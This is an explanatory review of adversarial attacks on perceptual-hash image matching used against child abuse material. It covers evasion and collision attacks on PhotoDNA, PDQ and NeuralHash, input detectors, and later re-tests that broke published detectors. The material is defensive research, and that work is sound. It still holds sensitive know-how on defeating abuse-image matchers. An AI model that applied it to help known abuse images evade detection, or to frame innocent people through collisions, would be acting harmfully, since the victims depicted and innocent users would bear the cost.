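# Defences against adversarial images in perceptual-hash matching: input detectors, hardened hashes and a final cryptographic step

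## How image matching works and how it is attacked

Image matching lets a platform automatically recognise copies of pictures it has already identified as illegal or unwanted. The platform stores a short code for each of these pictures, computes the same kind of code for every new upload, and looks for codes that agree. The code is a perceptual hash, which stays the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes, recompresses or slightly crops the picture, so the platform can still recognise the copy. Platforms use image matching mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but also against terrorist propaganda and copyright infringement. The technique is vulnerable to adversarial images, which somebody has deliberately altered to change the system's decision while keeping them almost the same to a human viewer.

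Many large services depend on such matching. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition, an industry body against online child sexual abuse, reported using PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. Safer Hash, from the non-profit Thorn, had 21 users among the members, and PDQ, from Facebook (now Meta), had 13, while 17 members ran their own systems. The counts overlap because many companies run several tools. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, lists PhotoDNA as its tool for known images in its *Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA) Media Scanning Report* (2026).

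### From upload to decision

Suppose a user uploads a copy of a picture that a platform has already removed. The server decodes the file and shrinks the picture to a small standard size, which discards fine detail and reduces the computation needed in later steps. It then computes the perceptual hash and compares it with the reference list, the stored hashes of known images. For hashes made of bits, the usual measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two hashes differ. The upload counts as a match if its distance to any entry is at most the match threshold, which the operator sets. The operator then blocks the upload or passes it to a reviewer, and in the case of CSAM reports it to the authorities.

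Matching doesn't require anyone to look at the known picture, and the list of hashes can be shared without the pictures. When Facebook announced PDQ in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), it cited as an advantage that firms and non-profits can exchange hashes more easily than files.

An older method compares files by cryptographic hash, using a function such as SHA-256. The output changes completely when any bit of the input changes, and recovering the input from the output is infeasible if the input is hard to guess. Forensic examiners use cryptographic hashes to find CSAM, but *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) points out that changing a single bit of the file defeats them. Saving a JPEG again at a different quality setting is enough. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate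 small changes, and every attack on image matching exploits this tolerance.

Three perceptual hashes recur throughout the research on defences. The oldest is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing in 2009. It outputs a list of 144 numbers, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat as a 1,152-bit code, with eight bits per number, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Microsoft has never published the design, but according to early accounts, PhotoDNA converts the picture to black and white, divides it into squares and measures the shading in each. The distance between two PhotoDNA hashes is the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers, not the number of bits that differ.

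PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and its workings are public. According to the documentation for a third-party version on pkg.go.dev, the program first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to shades of grey, and smooths it down to a 64 by 64 grid. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and keeps a 16 by 16 block of numbers that give the strength of the coarse patterns. Each of these 256 numbers becomes a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 if it is below. Compression mostly disturbs the fine patterns, which PDQ discards, so a recompressed copy usually has nearly all the same bits as the original.

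NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021 as part of a plan to check photographs on users' own devices, replaces the fixed transform with a neural network. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, describe two stages. The network first turns the picture into 128 numbers that summarise its content. The program then multiplies these by a fixed matrix, whose entries Apple drew at random, to get 96 numbers, and keeps only their signs, recording 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Each bit therefore records which side of a plane the picture falls on in a 128-dimensional space. A very slight change can move a picture across a plane it lies close to, which flips the bit. PDQ has the same sensitivity wherever a number is close to the median.

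### An example with eight bits

Codes of 96 or 256 bits are hard to follow by eye, so this example uses 8-bit codes and a match threshold of 2, which lets the whole problem fit in a small table. The reference list holds one entry, the code of the original picture.

| Image | Code | Distance from the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10110010 | 0 | match |
| Recompressed copy | 10110011 | 1 | match |
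| Copy altered to evade | 10101011 | 3 | no match |
| Unrelated picture | 11010111 | 4 | no match |
| The same unrelated picture, altered | 10110111 | 2 | match |

The recompressed copy is correctly matched to the original. The evading copy still looks like the original to a person, but three of its hash bits have changed, so it goes undetected. The unrelated picture starts at distance 4 from the original. An attacker alters it until two more bits agree, which reduces the distance to 2, and the harmless picture then counts as a copy of a forbidden one.

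SHA-256 turns the first two codes, 10110010 and 10110011, into 256-bit digests that agree in about half their positions, as two random strings would, even though the codes differ in only one bit. The distance between the digests carries no information about the distance between the codes. A system that stores only digests can test only whether two codes are exactly equal, so it would no longer match the harmless recompressed copy. A digest also keeps its input secret only if the input is hard to guess. There are only 256 possible 8-bit codes, so anyone can hash them all and look up which one produced a given digest.

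A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 lie within distance 2 of the original, so a random picture would match about one time in seven. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch the evading copy in the table, but 93 codes would then match, more than a third of the total. Longer codes make this trade-off much less severe. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others and found that under PDQ and NeuralHash, unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits on average. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, two unrelated PDQ codes would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The PDQ specification recommends a threshold of 31, about twelve standard deviations below that average, so chance matches should be extremely rare.

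Researchers often test at looser settings. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a perceptual hash with provable guarantees, uses thresholds of 90 for PDQ, 1,800 for PhotoDNA and 20 for NeuralHash, as earlier studies did. The PhotoDNA threshold allows an average difference of 12.5 on each of the 144 numbers. For PDQ, on the same coin-toss assumption, a threshold of 90 gives a chance match roughly once in a million pairs, which is too often for a platform that compares each upload with several million entries. PDQ therefore appears harder to evade, and easier to collide with, in a test at 90 than it would be in service at 31. Apple wanted copies to have exactly the same NeuralHash, which amounts to a threshold of zero.

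The coin-toss assumption also underestimates how often different pictures get identical or similar codes. If 96-bit codes were random, finding two identical ones should take about 2<sup>48</sup> codes, some 280 trillion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested hashes on unaltered pictures of human faces only. With NeuralHash, they found several pairs of different faces with identical codes after 2<sup>16</sup> (about 65,000) evaluations. With PhotoDNA, they found near-matches after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. An average distance of one half over assorted holiday photographs is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the codes will be for pictures that share a subject and a layout, which are the ones most likely to be confused in practice.

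### Evasion and collision

Let *h(x)* be the hash of an image *x*, *D* the distance between two hashes, and *t* the match threshold. Two images *x* and *y* match when *D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ t*. Let *δ* be the change an attacker makes to an image, and *ε* the largest change that still counts as nearly invisible.

In an evasion attack the attacker has a known image *x* and looks for a change that satisfies

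*D(h(x), h(x + δ)) > t*, with the size of *δ* at most *ε*.

In a deliberate collision the attacker starts from a different image *y*, which does not match *x*, and looks for a change that satisfies

*D(h(x), h(y + δ)) ≤ t*, with the size of *δ* at most *ε*.

Collisions can also occur by accident, as with the faces, and then *δ* is zero. Causing a collision deliberately is usually harder than evading a match. In the 8-bit example, an evading image can have any of the 219 codes outside the threshold, while a colliding image must have one of the 37 within it. The imbalance is far greater with 256 bits.

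Evasion and collision attacks harm different people. When a known abuse image evades the matcher, it circulates again and harms the person it depicts. When the picture is a copyrighted photograph, evasion harms its owner. Collisions harm people who have done nothing wrong. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe how an attacker could incriminate somebody by sending an innocent-looking picture whose hash equals that of illegal content. Yang and colleagues note that large numbers of colliding images could also overload the platform's system with false matches. They add that some services keep an allowlist of approved images, and an illegal picture that collides with an entry on it gets through, so a collision can work as an evasion.

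Both inequalities depend on how the size of a change is measured. Researchers usually store each colour value of a pixel as a number between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255, and measure the change in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few large changes and many tiny ones can have the same L2 norm.

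The two scales are easy to confuse. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the size to which Yang and colleagues shrink most of their test images, has 12,288 values. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 norm is about 3.5. An L2 limit of 0.3 on the same picture allows an average change of less than one step of 1/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or a change of 76 steps if it all goes into one value. The same L2 limit allows a smaller average change in a larger picture, because more values share the total. Neither norm suits crops and rotations, which a person barely notices but which move nearly every pixel. Bhatia and Meng instead use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness and contrast of two pictures and how their patterns vary together, and gives identical pictures a score of 1. SSIM is also unreliable when a picture is rotated.

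### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows how the system works. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of add-on protection for existing hashes, takes this to mean full knowledge of the hash function, the distance measure, the threshold and any defence in place. If the hash function is a neural network, the attacker can use this knowledge to calculate how to adjust each pixel to change the hash as desired. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs, and must either learn from many trial images or prepare an image against a different hash and hope it also works on this one.

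Sun and colleagues measured a large difference between white-box and black-box attacks on eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks. Before they added any defence, white-box attacks evaded matching in 98.6% of attempts on average and black-box attacks in 20.6%. Black-box attackers may do better than this, since the figure reflects particular attacks with particular budgets. With only black-box access to NeuralHash, Bhatia and Meng changed its output in all of 10,000 trials while keeping the pictures nearly identical, with an average SSIM of 0.981. However, they counted a single flipped bit as success, which is the right test for a system that requires exact equality but does not establish whether the attack would evade one that tolerates 20 differing bits.

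The difficulty of an attack depends largely on where the hash runs. If it runs on a platform's server, an outsider has to upload a picture and wait to see whether it is removed, and may lose the account with each attempt. An expert can reverse-engineer a hash function that runs on the user's phone. Researchers extracted Apple's NeuralHash network from iPhone firmware and published the means to run it, which let attackers compute as many hashes as they liked without sending anything to Apple. Attackers trying to evade detection do not need the reference list, because they can compare the altered copy's hash with the original's. A targeted collision also requires a hash from the list.

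The point still matters even though Apple withdrew the plan. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose, and governments are considering similar checks on phones for encrypted messaging. The server-side functions are not secret either. Facebook published PDQ itself, and a software library containing PhotoDNA leaked in 2021, so white-box access is a realistic assumption for all three functions. However, breaking the hash does not necessarily break the service around it. The blog Educated Guesswork argued this about the extracted NeuralHash in 2021, reasoning that evasion and forgery were predictable and that Apple had countermeasures, though imperfect ones.

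An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the hash. For example, a filter that recognises the faint noise left by one popular attack may catch nearly all of that attack's images in a test. The result would be accurate but almost worthless, because an attacker who learns of the filter will look for changes that shift the hash without leaving that noise. An attack designed to get around a known defence is called an adaptive attack. The defender must deploy a system first, and the attacker can then study it and respond. A success rate against older attacks therefore measures only how well the defence works against attackers who do not know it exists. Even a good result against adaptive attacks holds only for the attacks that testers tried.

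### How researchers measure success

The basic measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within stated limits on visible change and effort. Effort often means the number of trial images the attacker may submit. The success rate also depends on the choice of starting images. Sun and colleagues count an evasion only if the image matched before the attack, so that copies the hash would have missed anyway do not inflate the rate.

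Some defences add an input detector, a test that tries to flag an adversarial image before the operator trusts its match result. The detector's miss rate is the share of adversarial images it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags. (For a matcher, the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images it wrongly matches.) A low miss rate is easy to get if one ignores the false-positive rate, but on a large platform the false-positive rate matters more. With ten million uploads a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged images daily.

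Researchers use the ROC-AUC to compare hash functions without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the hashes of a picture and its modified copy are closer together than those of two unrelated pictures. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ROC-AUC measures performance under ordinary changes such as cropping and recompression, so a hash function with an excellent score can still fail completely under attack.

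All of these figures come from trials. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to the image below a stated size can alter the decision, whatever the attacker does or knows. Researchers report it either as a certified radius, which is the size of change up to which the proof holds for a given image, or as the share of test images for which a proof exists at a given size. The proof covers only the kinds of change it defines. Sun and colleagues certify small additions to the pixel values, measured by L2 norm, and test crops, rotations and colour shifts separately by experiment because the proof does not extend to them.

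Defenders can intervene at several points between upload and decision, and the nine cases are arranged in that order. The first are detectors that examine the incoming image or the stream of queries around it. Next are changes to the hash and how it is compared, followed by cryptographic steps that act on the finished hash. The last is Apple's design, which combined several layers in one system.

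## A detector that screens images before a hash search

*Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) describes an input detector for image search engines. The detector runs three tests on each incoming image and rejects any image that fails at least one. In most experiments, it missed fewer than 1% of adversarial images when attackers did not know about it. When attackers did know, it missed about 60% in the worst case.

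The detector was made to protect search by category, where somebody submits a picture of a dog and expects to get other dogs. A platform that checks uploads against a reference list is instead looking for copies of particular pictures. This section first explains the detector's tests for category search, then discusses whether they would work on a reference list.

### How category search works

Category search uses a neural network that gives similar codes to pictures of the same kind of thing. For an image *x* the network outputs *K* numbers, *f(x)*, each between −1 and 1. As in NeuralHash, the code keeps only their signs:

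*h(x) = sign(f(x))*, a code of *K* values that are each −1 or +1.

Training aims to give pictures in the same category nearly the same code and to push each output close to −1 or +1, so that rounding changes it little. The search engine stores the codes of all its images and returns the *k* images whose codes are closest to the query's.

An untargeted attack corresponds to evasion. It moves an image's code as far as possible from the original, so the search returns irrelevant pictures. A targeted attack moves the code towards that of a chosen category, which corresponds to a deliberate collision. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a seller who makes a search for a husky return a particular brand of dog food.

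The researchers first tried to harden the network itself by training it on adversarial images. In the most robust version, search quality on ordinary images fell from 0.854 to 0.769, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a strong attack still reduced search quality to 0.130. They therefore kept the original network and screened its inputs instead. Their detector needs no examples of attacks because its thresholds come only from ordinary images. A detector trained on known attacks might miss new ones.

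### The distance test

The distance test measures how far the image's code is from the codes of its own search results. If *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub> are the top *k* results, the score is their mean Hamming distance from the query:

*C*<sub>1</sub> = (1/*k*) × the sum of *D(h(x<sub>i</sub>), h(x))* over the *k* results.

The detector rejects the image if this score is too high. An ordinary photograph of a dog has a low score because many other dog photographs have nearly the same code. An untargeted attack moves the photograph's code away from theirs without moving it close to any other image's code, so the score rises.

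Xiao and colleagues calculate how large the difference should be in an ideal network, where all images in a category share one code and the codes of different categories are as far apart as possible. Suppose there are *C* categories, and consider a single bit. The codes differ most when half the categories have +1 there and half have −1. Of the *C(C − 1)/2* pairs of categories, *C²/4* then differ in that bit, so the probability that two categories differ is

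*p = (C²/4) / (C(C − 1)/2) = C / (2(C − 1))*.

The probability *p* that two categories differ in a given bit is 0.556 for ten categories and 0.505 for a hundred, and it approaches one half as the number of categories grows. If the *K* bits are independent, the distance between two categories follows a binomial distribution with mean *Kp* and variance *Kp(1 − p)*.

If an attacker flips every bit of a dog's code, the new code differs from the code for cats exactly where the old one agreed with it, so a distance of *d* becomes *K − d*. The mean distance becomes *K(1 − p)* and the variance stays the same. For a 64-bit code and many categories, *p* is one half, so the mean is 32 and the variance is 16, which is a standard deviation of 4. About 99.7% of distances fall within three standard deviations of the mean, between 20 and 44, whereas an ordinary image in the ideal network has a distance of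 0.

The test averages over the closest codes, so an adversarial image's score is usually near the bottom of that range. With 100 categories and independent distances, the closest category would be about 22 bits away, which is still easy to distinguish from 0. Real networks separate the two groups less cleanly because images in a category do not all get the same code. Attackers can also stop before flipping every bit.

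### The rounding test

The rounding test adds up the differences between the network's outputs and the rounded values:

*C*<sub>2</sub> = the sum of |*h<sub>j</sub>(x) − f<sub>j</sub>(x)*| over all *K* positions.

Here a low score is suspicious. In an invented example with a four-bit code, an ordinary image might produce the outputs 0.9, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.8, which round to 1, −1, 1 and −1, with a total gap of 1.0. An image altered to get the same code might produce 0.99, −0.98, 0.99 and −0.99, with a total gap of 0.05. The two hashes are identical, but the second image's outputs are unusually close to the code.

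This happens because a hash bit jumps from one value to the other, so an attacker cannot measure gradual progress towards a target. The attacks that Xiao and colleagues studied therefore use the continuous outputs and reduce their distance from the target code step by step. This pushes the outputs almost exactly to −1 and +1, closer than training can bring them for ordinary images. The test also caught about 60% of untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even though those attacks have no target code.

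### The blur test

For the blur test, the detector makes a blurred copy of the image, *t(x)*, by replacing each pixel with an average of those around it. It then compares the network's outputs for the two versions:

*C*<sub>3</sub> = *D(f(t(x)), f(x))*.

The outputs are not yet rounded, so counting differing bits would lose information. Xiao and colleagues instead use a continuous form of the Hamming distance, ½(*K − u·v*), where *u·v* is the sum of the products of corresponding outputs. For codes made only of −1 and +1, this equals the ordinary Hamming distance. The detector rejects images with a high score. Adversarial changes often form a fine pattern that blurring partly removes, while the main content of the picture survives.

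The idea comes from work on classifiers, networks that assign a label to an image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced the number of colours in an image or smoothed it, and flagged the image if the classifier's prediction changed too much. With about 5% false positives, they detected 98% of adversarial images on a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They tested the defence against attackers who did not know about it, and left its robustness against those who did for further study.

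Later versions change the image in different ways. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes one that adjusts the amount of smoothing to suit each image and flags the image if the predicted class changes. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), a study of medical images, proposes adding random noise and checking whether the label stays the same. A hash network gives the blur test more information than a single label does, because the test can measure a shift in any of the *K* outputs.

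### Attackers who do not know about the detector

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. Images in the last two can have several labels, such as a person and a bicycle. ResNet50, a standard network, computed the hashes. The attackers knew the network, its weights and the data, but did not know about the detector. They could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Every detector in the comparison had a false-positive rate of 5%.

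The table gives the miss rates on two of the datasets. The competing detectors all come from work on classifiers. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how neighbouring images are spread out inside the network, and the other four compare an image with a smoothed copy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 14.90% | 4.00% | 21.78% | 6.40% |
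| Median smoothing | 13.40% | 54.30% | 8.54% | 19.20% |
| Non-local smoothing | 18.80% | 18.10% | 2.62% | 3.40% |
| Adaptive noise reduction | 54.00% | 48.30% | 4.05% | 4.30% |
| Mean blur | 11.60% | 26.90% | 0.76% | 4.54% |
| Three tests combined | 7.50% | 0.40% | 0.42% | 0.34% |

The combined detector has the lowest miss rate in every column, but blurring alone does nearly as well against untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The other two tests help most on CIFAR-10 and against targeted attacks. On MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, the combined detector missed no untargeted attacks, and it missed 1.12% and 1.29% of targeted ones, respectively. Local intrinsic dimensionality did better against targeted attacks on NUS-WIDE, missing only 0.08%. On ImageNet, however, it missed 76% of the images from another attack, one that looks for the smallest change that works, while the combined detector missed 0.47%.

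A further experiment, with a pixel limit of 32, measured how much each test contributed. On CIFAR-10, the blur test alone caught 81.6% of untargeted and 74.6% of targeted attacks. Adding the distance test raised the untargeted figure to 98.7%, and adding the rounding test instead raised the targeted figure to 98.3%. Neither addition had much effect on the other figure. On MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, the distance test added nothing to the other two.

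The detector also runs quickly, averaging under 50 milliseconds per image, and most of the extra work is processing the blurred copy. However, the miss rates depend on how strong the test attacks were, and *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that the attacks then in use on deep hashing were weaker than they could have been.

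### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector must pass all three tests at once. The altered image must have a code close to those of ordinary images, must not fit that code too well, and must keep roughly the same outputs after blurring. These requirements conflict to some extent. When Xiao and colleagues gave more weight to avoiding the rounding test, the other two tests detected the images more reliably.

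In the attackers' best case, the detection rate fell to about 40%, and about 45% of attempts produced a working adversarial image. If the detection rate applies to those working images, about 27 attempts in 100 produced a working image that passed the detector. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the detector greatly restricts what attackers can do. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can test images privately and upload only those that pass, so the low success rate mainly adds computing time.

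In another experiment on all four datasets, described in the appendix, the attackers could change each colour value by up to 32 steps, an eighth of the full range. Changes that large are often visible. The false-positive rates are also higher than in the main comparison.

| Share of attacks detected | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS-COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, 10% false positives | 95.6% | 88.2% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
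| Three tests, 20% false positives | 97.9% | 91.8% | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Mean blur alone, 10% false positives | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Blurring alone almost completely fails here, although it was the best of the rival detectors on ImageNet when attackers did not know about it. The combined detector does much better, detecting an average of 73% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate. Its detection rate cannot be higher at 5%, because a stricter limit on false positives never catches more attacks.

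The results on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE are the most worrying for a platform because photographs in these datasets, like people's own, often contain several objects. Attackers unaware of the detector were easier to catch on these datasets than on the others, but attackers who knew about it were harder to catch. Xiao and colleagues don't explain this reversal. They also designed the informed attacks themselves, which is a limited test because outsiders have broken other detectors that passed their designers' tests.

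### False alarms on a large platform

A false-positive rate of 5% is acceptable for comparing detectors but far too high for screening every upload. Suppose a platform receives 100 million images a day and 1,000 of them are adversarial. The second number is invented, since nobody knows the true figure. Let *π* be the share of uploads that are adversarial, *r* the detection rate and *q* the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

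*πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)*.

At the ImageNet miss rate of 0.42%, the detector catches about 996 of the 1,000 adversarial images. It also flags 5% of the other 99,999,000, or nearly 5 million, so about one flag in 5,000 is correct. At ten seconds per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 14,000 hours.

Reducing the miss rate to zero would add only four correct flags. Even with 100,000 adversarial images a day, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. To make half the flags correct in the original example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, 5,000 times lower. Xiao and colleagues give no miss rate at that false-positive rate. Measuring one would take a very large test, because 100,000 ordinary images would produce only one false alarm on average.

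This problem is well known in copy detection. Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) report in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* that people upload billions of images a day to Facebook's systems and that most queries have no match. They argue that false positives increase so quickly at this scale that a platform can act only on matches it is very confident about.

A platform could still use the detector if a flag led to another automatic check, such as comparison with a different hash, rather than to rejection or human review. It could also run the detector only on images that match the reference list, to find deliberate collisions. If 10,000 uploads matched in a day, a 5% false-positive rate would produce at most 500 false alarms. A flag should not cancel the match automatically, because some flagged images would be real copies of abuse images. This approach doesn't work for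 evasion, because an evading image does not match the list and the detector would have to look for it among all the ordinary uploads.

### Would it work with a list of known images?

Douze and colleagues divide image similarity into levels, from strictest to loosest: identical files, edited copies, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category. Xiao and colleagues evaluated their detector at the loosest level. Known-image matching looks for copies, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the detector on that task, but existing measurements of hash distances suggest how each test would perform.

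The distance test depends on ordinary images having close neighbours, as they do in category search, where the database contains many other pictures of the same kind of thing. An ordinary holiday photograph usually has no close neighbour on a reference list, because it is not a copy of anything on the list. For PDQ, McKeown and Buchanan measured distances between unrelated pictures that had an average of 128 bits and a standard deviation of about 8, as they would if each bit were set by a coin toss. If distances follow a normal distribution with those values, the closest of a million unrelated entries would be roughly 90 bits away from an ordinary upload.

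| Image | Category search, ideal 64-bit code | Reference list of a million images, 256-bit PDQ code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0 from its search results | about 90 from the closest entry |
| Recompressed known image | 0 from its search results | about 2 from its own entry |
| Image altered to evade | roughly 20 or more from its search results | more than 31 from its own entry |

A large distance is a sign of an attack in category search, but almost every innocent upload is also far from every entry on the reference list, so the distance test cannot distinguish it from an evading image. Averaging the distances to several neighbours makes the test less useful. If the list has only one entry for each known picture, an exact copy has one neighbour at distance 0 and the rest at about 90 or more. Its average over ten neighbours would be about 80, so the test would flag even an exact copy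 as suspicious.

Two weaker forms of the test might still be useful. The first adds a looser match threshold, so the platform could examine an upload more carefully if its code is 50 bits from an entry's, which is much closer than would normally happen by chance. An attacker can get past this by moving the code further away. The second looks for codes that are almost the exact opposite of an entry's. McKeown and Buchanan point out that these are as unlikely by chance as identical codes and may deserve to count as matches. An attack that flips as many bits as possible would produce such a code, but one that flips only about half would produce a code that looks like an unrelated image's.

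The ablation results give a rough idea of how much detection drops without the distance test. With a pixel limit of 32, the detector caught 98.8% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with all three tests and 81.7% without the distance test. On ImageNet the figure fell from 99.2% to 95.0%. Untargeted attacks correspond to evasion, so without the distance test the detector misses more of the attacks that let known abuse images back onto a platform.

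The rounding test would need changes to work with NeuralHash or PDQ. The networks that Xiao and colleagues used learn to produce outputs near −1 and +1, but the numbers that NeuralHash and PDQ turn into bits have no such target values. A defender could instead look for numbers that lie unusually far from the point where the bit flips. It is unknown whether deliberate collisions produce such numbers, and an attacker only needs to put each number on the correct side of that point. The test is also of little use against evasion, because the attacker is not aiming for a particular code.

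The blur test is the most likely to carry over, because a perceptual hash should hardly change when an ordinary image loses fine detail. McKeown and Buchanan found that heavy JPEG compression changed on average less than 1 of NeuralHash's 96 bits and about 2 of PDQ's 256, so a much larger change after a slight blur would stand out. But the hashes of some ordinary images change far more. In the worst case, compression changed a third of the NeuralHash bits and 45% of the PDQ bits, and rare cases like these determine whether a false-positive rate of 0.001% is achievable.

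The blur test may also find little with PDQ, because PDQ ignores fine detail and an attack on it has to alter the coarse patterns that survive blurring. With NeuralHash, blurring might remove enough of the attack to bring the hash back towards that of the unaltered image. The platform could then search the list with the hashes of both the uploaded image and its blurred copy, and a match would be far more useful than a general suspicion of tampering. This would work at best against attackers who are unaware of the defence, since informed attackers completely defeated blurring on its own.

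### Newer detectors

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published input detector built specifically for perceptual hashes. In their August 2026 review of earlier defences, Sun and colleagues discuss hardened and certified hashes but no detector of this kind. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that NeuralHash had no system to prevent collisions or evasion. Recent detectors still focus on image classifiers.

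*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that might work in front of a hash because it needs no access to the system under attack. It uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image fits a caption, to compare each image with ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the results into one score. The detector needs only 200 ordinary images for calibration and takes about 9 milliseconds per image. It had the best average result on three of the four classifiers tested.

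Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also measure how a model responds to an image paired with many captions, but they train a small network to recognise suspicious patterns in the responses. Like the blur test, the network uses how much the responses change when the image changes slightly, along with other features. The attacks in their experiments targeted the same model whose responses the detector uses. An image altered to fool PDQ or NeuralHash might disturb that model much less.

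The CLIP detector of Krakover and colleagues uses captions about noise, tampering and digital distortion, which probably also fit the screenshots, heavily compressed memes and filtered photographs that people upload in large numbers. Before using the detector, an operator would need to measure its false-positive rate on such images precisely enough to tell whether it is as low as the base-rate calculation requires.

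## What happened when published detectors were tested again

Published detectors have usually done much worse in later tests than in their designers' own. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, where an attacker tries to make a network mislabel an image. It matters for image matching too, because the designers of the three-test detector built the informed attacks on it themselves, and the later tests give an idea of how well results from designers' own tests hold up.

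### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. Two compared images statistically with ordinary ones, one switched off random parts of the original network to see whether the label changed, and one blurred the image.

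Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but had to train a copy on different data. A stronger attack made six of the detectors much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. For example, a network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

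Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. The table gives results for five of them on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. The last column gives the average change an informed attacker needed, so a large increase would mean the detector had made attacks more visible.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it | L2 change, without and with detector |
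|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label, MNIST | 98.5% detected | every attack succeeds | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% detected | every attack succeeds | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected | complete defeat | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| Random switching-off, MNIST | 75% detected | 98% of attacks succeed | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Blurring, MNIST | 80% of wrong labels corrected | no protection | no increase |

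The detector based on random switching-off held up best. On CIFAR-10, it made the change needed to evade detection about five times larger, though people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. That result alone would have suggested a fairly robust detector, but they traced the failure to how they had set up the attack, corrected it, and succeeded 98% of the time.

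Another detector identified adversarial digits by their variation in directions where ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always zero and attacks leave faint marks. The difference was specific to MNIST and disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped only a little. Attackers who trained their own copy of the detector with the extra label succeeded 98% of the time. Their changes had to be more than twice as large as those of attackers with full knowledge, but nearly all of that increase came from the secrecy of the classifier. The changes were only 4% larger than those needed against an equally secret classifier with no detector.

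### Thirteen defences in 2020

In 2017 hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner required such a test for any proposed defence. The attacker must know the complete defence, and if the designers later change it, they must test it again with a new attack. By 2020 nearly all designers reported adaptive tests, so the question became whether those tests were good enough.

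In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Four of the defences protected image classifiers by rejecting suspicious images. The researchers measured performance mainly by robust accuracy, the share of test images that an attacker cannot turn into an undetected error.

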